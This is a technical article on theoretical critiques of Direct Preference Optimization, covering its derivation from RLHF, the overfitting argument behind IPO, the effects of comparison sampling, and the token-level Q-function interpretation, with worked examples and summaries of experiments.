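# Theoretical critiques of Direct Preference Optimization: overfitting, IPO and the token-level view

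## DPO in 2023: the derivation and what it assumes

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to use such comparisons. DPO replaces RLHF's two training stages with one. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the mathematical claim that, under certain conditions, the single stage produces the same model as the two. Other researchers began disputing those conditions in October 2023, and from 2024 to 2026 researchers have also examined what the "secret" reward measures.

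In 2026 DPO is a cheap, common step in building open models, but the strongest models mostly depend on other methods. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls it "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says large-scale reinforcement learning became central to training recipes in 2025. One current example of DPO is a small model that writes cited scientific reports, announced in October by Wiggers (2026) in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta*. The model card for Ai2's *AstaBrief-8B* lists only imitation of example reports and DPO as its training, with two other AI models judging each preference pair.

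### Preference pairs and the two stages of RLHF

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model follows instructions, but Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that it can still give unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe answers. For the next step, preference training, developers collect two responses to a prompt x, ask a person which is better, and record the winner y_w and the loser y_l as a preference pair. They usually collect comparisons because it is hard to get people to rate the quality of a text with an absolute number.

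The DPO derivation treats the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution π(y|x) over all possible responses y to the prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

In the first stage of RLHF, developers train a reward model, a separate network that assigns each response a score r(x,y). To get from scores to comparisons they need an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

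p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%, and no finite lead gives 100%. This is a strong assumption because the odds for some pairs determine the odds for others. If people choose A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, they must choose A over C at exactly 6 to 1. The assumption also rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Under this assumption, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression, which chooses r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

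In the second stage, developers train the policy to earn high scores without moving far from the reference policy. They maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself produces. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number β sets its price. Without the penalty the policy could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly.

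The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward), and the policy has to generate new responses at every step.

### The derivation

DPO starts from the second-stage objective, whose exact solution researchers already knew. Take a single prompt. Write out the KL penalty, divide by β and flip the sign, and the task becomes to minimise the average, over responses from π, of

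log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ].

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't, because its values don't add up to 1 over all responses, so divide it by its own sum:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and the rescaled denominator, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on log Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical, so there is one best policy:

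π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. It is of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of length 100 alone.

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

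r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome sum is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both. It cancels:

p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) ).

The right-hand side contains no reward model. It expresses the chance of each human choice through the best policy alone. So one can put a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π* and fit it to the recorded choices, just as one would have fitted a reward model. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

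L = − log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

Computing the DPO loss requires four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under both the policy being trained and the reference policy. Lambert implements the core of the loss in four lines of code. Each training step pushes the log-probability of the winner up and that of the loser down, with more force on pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly. The policy generates nothing during training, so the pairs can come from a dataset that someone else has already collected.

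### The implicit reward

The quantity inside the loss has a name of its own. The implicit reward of a response is

r̂(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The implicit reward is positive if training has made a response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. With β = 0.1, doubling a response's probability gives it an implicit reward of about 0.07. The language model is "secretly" a reward model in the sense that anyone who has the trained policy and the reference policy can score a response by comparing the probabilities they assign to it.

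However, comparisons do not fully determine a reward. If every score changes by an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt, the differences between responses to the same prompt stay the same, and so do the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only in this way. They prove that equivalent rewards also have the same best policy, so the missing information does no harm in training. The extra factor exp(f(x)/β) appears in both the numerator of π* and Z(x), and cancels.

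The DPO paper's main theorem is that, if π_ref gives every response some probability, every family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the family gives this member, because it makes the new Z(x) equal to 1. DPO therefore loses no generality by using only implicit rewards, since any choice probabilities that a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent also follow from some policy's implicit reward.

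Implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts. If a response to one prompt has an implicit reward of 2 and a response to another has 1, people wouldn't necessarily think the first response better. Each prompt has its own offset, which can't be determined by comparing responses to the same prompt.

### How β sets the size of the change

Dividing the formula for π* at one response by the same formula at another removes Z(x) again. What remains, after taking logarithms, is the relation on which much of the later dispute turns:

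log(π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)) = log(π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) + (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β.

The best policy's log-odds between two responses are the reference log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, y₁ and y₂, and the reward for y₁ is higher by 1, so people choose it 73% of the time. If the reference policy gives y₁ a probability of 20%, its log-odds are −1.39. With β = 1, the formula adds 1 to the log-odds, giving −0.39, or a probability of 40%. With β = 0.1, it adds 10, giving 8.61, or 99.98%.

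The 2023 paper uses the smaller value of β by default, whatever reward scale the data imply. At that setting, the model is nearly certain to produce the response that judges prefer by roughly three to one. At β = 1, the optimal policy still produces the worse response more often than the better one, because the reference policy favored the worse response and the penalty limits how far the optimal policy moves from it. Both policies are exact solutions of the RLHF objective. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) later used cases where the optimal policy ranks the worse response higher to challenge the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent.

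### The equivalence claim and its conditions

Rafailov and colleagues claimed that the RLHF objective can be "optimized exactly" with a simple classification loss. This means that if developers solved both stages of RLHF perfectly, they would get the same policy as if they solved DPO perfectly on the same preferences. Real training runs stop early and use limited data, so the two methods may take different routes and produce different policies. Even in the ideal case, this equivalence requires four conditions.

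One assumption is that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It plays a narrower role than most summaries of DPO suggest. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when preferences violate the model, as long as some reward with finite values fits the comparisons best. But the shared policy is then built from scores that don't accurately describe people's choices. The October 2023 argument starts from the requirement that the reward be finite.

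The proof also assumes enough data, because it uses the true probability of each choice, while a dataset supplies only a sample of choices, often one per pair. DPO and methods that train a separate reward model can need very different amounts of data to get near the same solution. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, constructed a task in which the true reward depends on only k out of d features of a response. With n comparisons, the error of DPO falls no faster than d/n. A separate reward model that uses this sparsity can reduce the error to about (k log d)/n, which is far smaller when few features matter.

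Next, the comparisons have to cover the responses the model might give. The DPO loss contains β but no explicit KL penalty, and it depends only on responses in the dataset. Azar and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses, a uniform reference policy and comparisons between the first two only. They use a different loss, but the example also applies to DPO. If people choose y₁ over y₂ at 3 to 1 and β = 1, the data determine the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ but don't constrain the probability of y₃. A policy with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, and so does one with 3%, 1% and 96%.

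*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point in general form, and objects that the original derivation leaves out the distribution that generated the responses. It adds that a fixed dataset will rarely have enough coverage for the most capable models. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO has no performance guarantee when coverage is only partial. RLHF has some protection because it computes the KL penalty on responses that the policy itself produces, so the penalty becomes infinite if the policy starts to give a response that π_ref would never give. The algebra of the derivation does not show this difference, since the same β appears in both methods.

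The last condition is that the trainable policy can represent π*. Rafailov and colleagues assumed a policy that can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately, but a neural network has a limited number of parameters shared across all of them. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO without this assumption, given unlimited data. If both the reward model and the policy are expressive enough, both methods reach the optimum, as claimed in 2023. If the reward model is expressive enough but the policy is not, RLHF still finds the best policy available, while DPO can settle on a worse one. If the policy is expressive enough but the reward model is not, DPO has the advantage. This last case is realistic. In InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that set the pattern for RLHF, a reward model with 6 billion parameters was used to train a policy with 175 billion.

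## October 2023: the overfitting argument and IPO

In October 2023 Azar and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, rewrote DPO and RLHF in terms of preference probabilities instead of rewards. They concluded that β, which is supposed to keep the trained policy near the reference policy, stops working when one response wins every comparison. They proposed a new loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), to fix this.

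### ΨPO, a family of objectives

Let μ be the distribution that generated the responses people compared, and drop the prompt x from the notation. ΨPO maximises

E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy π, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. For a given y, the average of Ψ(p(y beats y′)) over μ plays the part of a reward. Call it g(y). The best policy then has the same form as before, with π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β).

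DPO and RLHF correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), the log-odds of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, p(y beats y′) is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), so its log-odds are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the best policy. So if the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF both maximise the average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty.

Log-odds are an odd thing to maximise because a small gain in a near-certain preference can count for more than a much larger gain in an uncertain one. Raising a preference from 0.50 to 0.60 changes a hundred choices in a thousand and adds 0.41 to the log-odds. Raising one from 0.99 to 0.999 changes only nine choices in a thousand but adds 2.31, more than five times as much.

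### Why β fails when preferences are certain

When the preference probability is 1, the log-odds are infinite, and so is the reward difference. The best policy shifts the reference log-odds by the reward difference divided by β. That shift is infinite whether β is 0.1 or 1,000, so the losing response gets a probability of zero.

People rarely agree completely, but a preference dataset can make it look as if they do. Suppose 80% of people prefer y₁ to y₂. A single label records a 100% preference for one response, and 20% of the time that response is y₂. With three labels, all three still agree 52% of the time. Preference datasets often have just one label per pair, and *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the share of incorrect or ambiguous labels at 20–40%, for both human and AI judges. A policy that fits such labels perfectly has overfitted, because it treats a sample of opinions as if everyone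 agreed.

In theory RLHF has the same flaw, because a reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would also need infinite scores. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its scores stay finite, so β still works in the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Several of the same researchers repeat the diagnosis in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). The account is plausible, but the 2023 paper includes no RLHF experiment to test it, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping DPO early can also limit the damage.

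### IPO's squared loss

IPO is the member of ΨPO with Ψ(q) = q. The quantity to maximise is then A(y), a response's average win rate against responses drawn from μ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between two responses' win rates, which is divided by β, is never more than 1.

Write h for the change in log-odds between two responses relative to the reference policy:

h(y,y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)).

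At the best policy, h(y,y′) = (A(y) − A(y′))/β for every pair. The dataset doesn't contain A, only a label I for each pair, which is 1 if y beat y′ and 0 if it lost. Azar and colleagues prove that I/β can replace the right-hand side as the target, so one can minimise the average of (h(y,y′) − I/β)². The individual targets are usually wrong, but the errors average out as long as y and y′ come independently from μ, because h is a term for y minus a term for y′.

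Each recorded pair enters this average twice, once in each order. With the winner first, it contributes (h − 1/β)². With the loser first, the target is 0 and h only changes sign, so it contributes h². Averaging the two and completing the square gives, up to a constant,

L_IPO = ( h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β) )².

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β) and rises beyond it.

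Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform, comparisons are drawn uniformly, and everyone prefers the same response. The preferred response has an average win rate of 0.75, because half of the draws compare it with itself and count as ties, and the other response has an average win rate of 0.25. IPO gives the preferred response a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, while DPO gives it a probability of 1 at both values of β.

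Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, where a always beats b and c, and b always beats c. Their average win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. At β = 1, IPO gives them probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The loss has a target gap of 0.5 in log-odds for every pair, but the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two, so the targets can't all be met. Minimizing the loss gives gaps of 1/3 between a and b, 1/3 between b and c, and 2/3 between a and c.

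Without the comparison between a and c, the targets no longer conflict, and IPO gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Adding that comparison lowers a's probability from 0.51 to 0.45, even though a wins it. More generally, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that, in a chain of n responses, adding every comparison the ranking implies shrinks the gap between best and worst to 2/n of its former size.

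### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on bandits, toy problems with a short list of actions and no prompts, and did not train a language model. The main tests had three actions and ran for 18,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, with ten random seeds. When the data consisted of the total order above, with each pair compared once, DPO converged to action a at every value of β, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large.

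Another test was meant to show that DPO gives a probability of zero to any action that never wins. As printed, its dataset has two comparisons, one in which y_a beats y_b and one in which y_b beats y_a. These data can't produce the reported result. Neither loss contains y_c, so its score doesn't change, and the two comparisons cancel, which leaves y_a and y_b level. Azar and colleagues printed the same dataset in their November 2023 preprint, so the error predates publication. A dataset in which y_a and y_c each beat y_b would fit the surrounding text. The general point still holds, because the probability of an action that loses all its comparisons does go to zero under DPO.

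The version published in 2024 adds a larger test with 1,000 actions that people like equally, so the correct policy is uniform. From 1,000 random comparisons, DPO produced a very uneven policy, with some probabilities as low as e^(−57), and raising β barely helped. IPO also failed at low β but came close to uniform at high β. This is the most convincing experiment because it resembles a real dataset, with many responses and few comparisons of each.

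The published version also adds a test with four actions and some cyclic preferences. The table gives the probability that the row's action beats the column's.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

At β = 0.1, according to Azar and colleagues, IPO favors y₄ and DPO favors y₁, because the 0.99 in the top row pulls DPO toward it. This is hard to square with the DPO loss. At its minimum, the slope with respect to each response's implicit reward r̂ is zero. If both members of each pair come independently from μ, this means that for every response y

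A(y) = Σ_y′ μ(y′) σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r̂(y) for every response, so a higher average win rate means a higher implicit reward. DPO therefore ranks responses in the same order as IPO and should favor y₄, whose row sums to 2.75, compared with 1.99 for y₁. Summing log-odds instead of probabilities also favors y₄, by 3.30 to 2.40.

Incomplete training wouldn't explain the discrepancy. Under plain gradient descent with uniform sampling, y₄ moves ahead of y₁ at the first step, and y₁ can't overtake it because the gradient favors y₄ whenever their scores are equal. Uneven sampling could explain it. If the pair y₁ and y₂ were sampled more than about 22 times as often as each other pair, DPO would favor y₁ and IPO would still favor y₄. Azar and colleagues don't describe how they sampled the pairs for this test. Unless the sampling was this uneven,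 IPO doesn't order the responses better than DPO does, and its advantage is that it limits how far apart the scores can go.

### Certainty and Bradley–Terry are separate problems

The 2023 paper attributes overfitting to the Bradley–Terry model, and so conflates two independent criticisms. The first is that certain preferences make rewards infinite, and the second is that real preferences may not fit the model at all.

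The total order is an extreme case of the Bradley–Terry model, with the scores infinitely far apart, and DPO collapses on it. If one comparison is reversed, so that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, every recorded preference is still certain, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. Yet the DPO loss has a finite minimum, where all three implicit rewards are equal, so the trained policy is identical to the reference policy.

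If some group of responses wins every comparison it has with responses outside the group, raising the whole group's scores always lowers the loss, so there is no finite minimum. If there is no such group, a finite minimum exists, and DPO and RLHF share an optimum even without the Bradley–Terry model, as noted earlier. The paper proves this shared optimum in Proposition 4. Every reward has a best policy, and the DPO loss of that policy equals the reward model's loss for that reward, so lowering one loss would lower the other.

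The overfitting argument is therefore mainly about sparse data. Researchers later studied empirically how far human preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

Fisch and colleagues analyse the sparse case, assuming that each response appears in only one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability freely. Every winner then wins all its comparisons, so every optimum of the DPO loss gives the losers zero probability. The winners' probabilities only have to be above zero, so an optimal policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data. In their account, β affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not where it ends up. A neural network can't set each probability entirely freely because it shares parameters across responses, but it has far more parameters than there are comparisons.

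### Finite targets without IPO, and IPO's own limits

A simpler repair keeps the logistic loss. Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed in 2023 to assume that each label is wrong with some small probability ε. This is a form of label smoothing, a standard technique for noisy labels. The loss becomes

−(1−ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh),

which is lowest when βh = log((1−ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1 the implicit rewards should differ by 2.2, which is finite. In the example with two responses, smoothed DPO gives the winner 0.90 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, however, h has to reach 22 and the loser's probability is below one in a billion. Label smoothing makes β work again, but the usual small β still allows an almost deterministic policy.

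IPO's target of h = 1/(2β) makes the implicit rewards differ by 0.5 for any β. For a single pair, smoothed DPO has the same optimum when ε = 0.38, so IPO behaves as if 38% of the labels were wrong. That is close to the top of the range of error rates in *ROPO*.

Another objection is that this target is the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO therefore pushes too hard on pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality and too little on pairs where one is much better. The criticism is fair, but when each pair has only one label, plain DPO doesn't distinguish between such pairs either, because its target is always infinite.

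IPO also does not solve the problem of coverage. Azar and colleagues' three-response example in the previous section was about the IPO loss, and their proof that IPO has a unique optimum requires μ to cover every response the reference policy can give. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection, that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference policy.

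### Comparisons on language models

The clearest evidence for IPO on a language model comes from *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025). Its theory concerns the curvature of the loss. The logistic loss flattens as h grows, so a policy can have nearly the minimum loss and still be far from the best policy. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, which gives a better guarantee, provided the data cover the responses that matter.

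They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters for 20,000 steps to summarise Reddit posts, and used a Gemini model to compare its summaries with those of the starting model. Both losses improved the summaries at first, but DPO's results peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO kept its gains. By the end, the average h was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, which means that DPO had multiplied the odds of the preferred summary over the rejected one by about 6 × 10^31, and IPO by about 100. Both losses also made the preferred summaries less probable, but DPO reduced their probability far more.

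This result, from a real model, matches the 2023 argument's prediction. But the model was small and was tested on only one task, and the judge was instructed to prefer "very short and high quality summaries", which would penalise any method that made summaries longer. Both runs also included a small explicit KL penalty that neither loss normally has, and DPO's collapse appeared only after 2,000 steps.

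Fisch and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on biased preference data. They trained a reward model to act as an oracle, used it to relabel a set of summary comparisons, and built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They then scored the trained policies with the oracle. When the longer summary won half the time or less, DPO and IPO both did significantly worse than methods that first fit a reward model and then train the policy to match that model's score differences, using a squared-error loss. IPO is roughly the special case of such a method in which the winner always scores a fixed amount more than the loser. The result fits Azar and colleagues' explanation of why RLHF is more robust than DPO, since restoring a separate reward model improved performance.

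IPO has also failed in at least one application. *POPri* (2025) describes a system that uses DPO to tune a generator of synthetic text, guided by feedback from users' devices. The developers tried IPO because DPO was overfitting, but the overfitting remained and next-token prediction got worse, so they went back to DPO.

### How the choice of comparisons affects both methods

IPO's optimum depends on which responses are sampled for comparison, because a response's average win rate depends on what it is compared with. DPO's optimum is the same whichever pairs people compare, provided the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and the data cover every response. In the total order of a, b and c, the log-odds gap that IPO puts between a and b is half the share of samples that are a or b, divided by β. At β = 0.1, the gap is 3.3 if c makes up a third of the samples and 0.5 if c makes up 90%. Filling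 a dataset with bad responses therefore shrinks the gap between two good ones toward zero.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO gives the highest probability to a response that beats every other one head to head. Suppose c beats both a and b 51% of the time, and a beats b 99% of the time. Under uniform sampling, a has an average win rate of 0.66 and c only 0.51, so IPO favors a. DPO does too, by the ranking argument above. Sampling better responses more often can correct this, but the right distribution depends on preferences that nobody knows in advance. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, IPO ranks the responses correctly under any sampling distribution.

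Oversampling good responses widens the gaps between them and makes the policy less varied. The effect compounds when developers train in rounds, using the current policy to generate new comparisons and as the new reference policy. Each round then adds another win-rate difference, divided by β, to the log-odds. When preferences form a consistent ranking, the total grows without limit and the policy ends up giving only the top response, which is the collapse IPO was designed to prevent. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can instead oscillate forever. Keeping the original reference policy throughout avoids a total collapse.

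Chen and colleagues derived similar results for DPO. They also simulated repeated IPO updates, without training a language model, on sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. In 4,924 sets with a consistent ranking, a smaller β or a reference policy that followed the current one more closely pushed the final policy toward a single response. In 118 sets with inconsistent preferences, the same changes made the oscillations larger on average.

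## April 2024: DPO read as a token-by-token method

The 2023 derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single action. But a language model picks one token at a time, and RLHF in practice trains it that way, with PPO applying the KL penalty and the value model at every token. To remove this mismatch, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) derives DPO again with each token as a separate action.

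"From r to Q*" derives the same loss as the original DPO paper, so it doesn't change how developers train a model, but it does change how one can interpret the trained model. Its subtitle calls the model "Secretly a Q-Function", meaning that it estimates how much reward to expect after each possible next token. If so, DPO might do credit assignment, which means learning which tokens made a response better or worse, even though people compared only whole responses.

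### The derivation

The state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. Appending a to s gives the next state s′. Each token can have a reward r(s,a). A response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to these sums.

Let V*(s) be the value of a state, which is the most that any policy can expect to earn from s onward, counting future rewards minus the KL penalty. It is zero once the response has ended. Choosing a is worth r(s,a) + V*(s′), so at each state the policy faces a small copy of the problem that DPO's authors solved for whole responses. The solution has the same form:

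π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s,a) + V*(s′))/β) / Z(s), with V*(s) = β log Z(s).

Rafailov and colleagues write this in terms of a Q-function, the value of choosing a particular token and then acting optimally:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V*(s′).

This is the soft Bellman equation. It includes the reference policy's log-probability in the reward, so π*(a|s) is exp(Q*(s,a)/β) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens.

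A language model produces its probabilities in the same way. It computes a number for each token, called the logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results. One can therefore read β times the logits as Q-values. These Q-values are determined only up to a constant for each state, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This interpretation applies to every language model, with or without preference training, since any policy is optimal for some reward function. DPO training adjusts the policy so that its corresponding reward function fits the comparisons.

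Solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V*(s) − V*(s′).

Now add this up over a response. The value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel, and the value at the end is zero. Only the value of the starting state s₀, the prompt, survives:

total reward = V*(s₀) + Σ β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

V*(s₀) is the same quantity as β log Z(x) in the 2023 derivation, and it cancels in the same way. The token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response, so the remaining terms give the DPO loss.

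### What a token's implicit reward means

A token's implicit reward is its own term in the sum, β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). Under the best policy it equals r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s), the token's reward plus the resulting change in value. Adding the change in a function of the state to a reward is called reward shaping, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Building on this, Rafailov and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that every token-level reward fitting the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent, up to shaping, to one of the form β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

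The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because "up to shaping" allows many different token-level rewards. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so any two ways of dividing the same response totals among tokens differ only by shaping. The theorem therefore guarantees that DPO can represent the right totals, but it doesn't determine which tokens earned the reward.

If the reward comes only at the end, as when people judge finished responses, every earlier token has a reward of zero, and its implicit reward is purely the change in expected future value. Take β = 1, responses of two tokens, and a reference policy that picks A or B with equal probability each time. AA earns a reward of 2 and everything else earns 0. After a first A, the value is log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43. After a first B it is 0, and at the start it is 0.95. The implicit rewards are therefore:

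| Token | Change in value | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| A at the start | 0.95 → 1.43 | 0.48 |
| A after A | 1.43 → 2 | 0.57 |
| B after A | 1.43 → 0 | −1.43 |
| B at the start | 0.95 → 0 | −0.95 |
| A or B after B | 0 → 0 | 0 |

The opening A earns nothing by itself, but it gets 0.48 because the reward is still possible after it. These numbers also depend on the reference policy. If the reference policy followed A with another A 99% of the time, the second A would get 0.01 instead of 0.57, although AA would still earn 2. An important token can therefore have a low implicit reward because the reference policy was already likely to produce it.

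The example assumes that training finds the best policy, which it may not. The DPO loss contains only response totals, and any language model's totals split into token terms by the chain rule of probability. If people compared all four responses, the totals would determine the policy and hence the split. But suppose they compare only AA with BB, and AA should lead by 2. One policy picks A first 88% of the time and then chooses evenly. Another chooses evenly at first and then picks A 88% of the time, whether the first token was A or B. Both have the same loss, but in AA all the credit goes to the first token under one policy and to the second token under the other. A real dataset covers a tiny share of possible responses, so whether DPO credits the right tokens depends on how the network generalises, which only experiments can settle.

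### The 2024 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on comparisons of summaries from the Reddit TL;DR dataset. To look for credit assignment, they took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an "entry level position" to a "management position". They then coloured each token by its implicit reward. The errors stood out and the other tokens changed little, even those between the two errors. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a few examples judged by eye, and they did not count how often the lowest reward falls on an error. They describe the evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

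The other experiment concerns search. Some systems improve a model's answers by using a separate value function to search over possible continuations. Substituting the formula for the reward into the search objective makes the intermediate values cancel again, leaving β times the log-probability of the text under π*, plus a constant. Searching for high reward, with the KL penalty included, is then the same as searching for text to which the DPO model assigns high probability. Beam search does roughly this by keeping the k most probable partial responses at each step.

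With five beams, win rates against the human-preferred summaries rose by 10–15% over a single beam, on 256 test prompts with GPT-4 as judge. The sampling error of a win rate at that sample size is about 3 percentage points, so the gain is probably real. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, which Rafailov and colleagues attribute to over-optimising an imperfect reward. The results fit the theory but don't test it closely. Beam search can help ordinary language models too, and the experiment compares DPO models only with one another, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from a learned reward. Beam search also doesn't require correct credit for each token, since it ultimately looks for probable whole responses.

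### Later tests of token rewards

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, reported a less favorable result. They plotted token rewards for a pair of answers to a question about sorting five numbers in descending order. DPO gave nearly uniform rewards, although it did give lower rewards to some wrong tokens, such as "13". This is again a single example. They propose editing the losing response into a better one and giving more weight to the tokens that differ. On question answering, the edited data alone raised average accuracy from 61.3% to 63.4%, more than the new weights alone, which raised it to 62.5%.

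Jiang and colleagues also argue that DPO assumes every token contributes equally, because it adds up the log-ratios without weights. That doesn't follow, since the log-ratios can themselves differ from token to token, as they do in the table above. The problem is that the loss doesn't ensure they differ at the right tokens.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that the scores carry some information. Yang, Liu and colleagues used a small DPO-trained model to score tokens, then trained larger models on only the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in preferred responses and the lowest-scoring 30% in rejected ones. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model won 15.5% of comparisons with this method and 13.5% with ordinary DPO. The loss function also differed, so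 this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting tokens, but SimPO, which has a similar loss and uses all tokens, reached 14.7%. The quality of the scores also mattered. When the scoring model was trained on less than 40% of the data, the smallest policy ended up worse than before training. Very small scoring models gave most tokens similar scores, so the near-uniform rewards that Jiang and colleagues saw may partly depend on the model.

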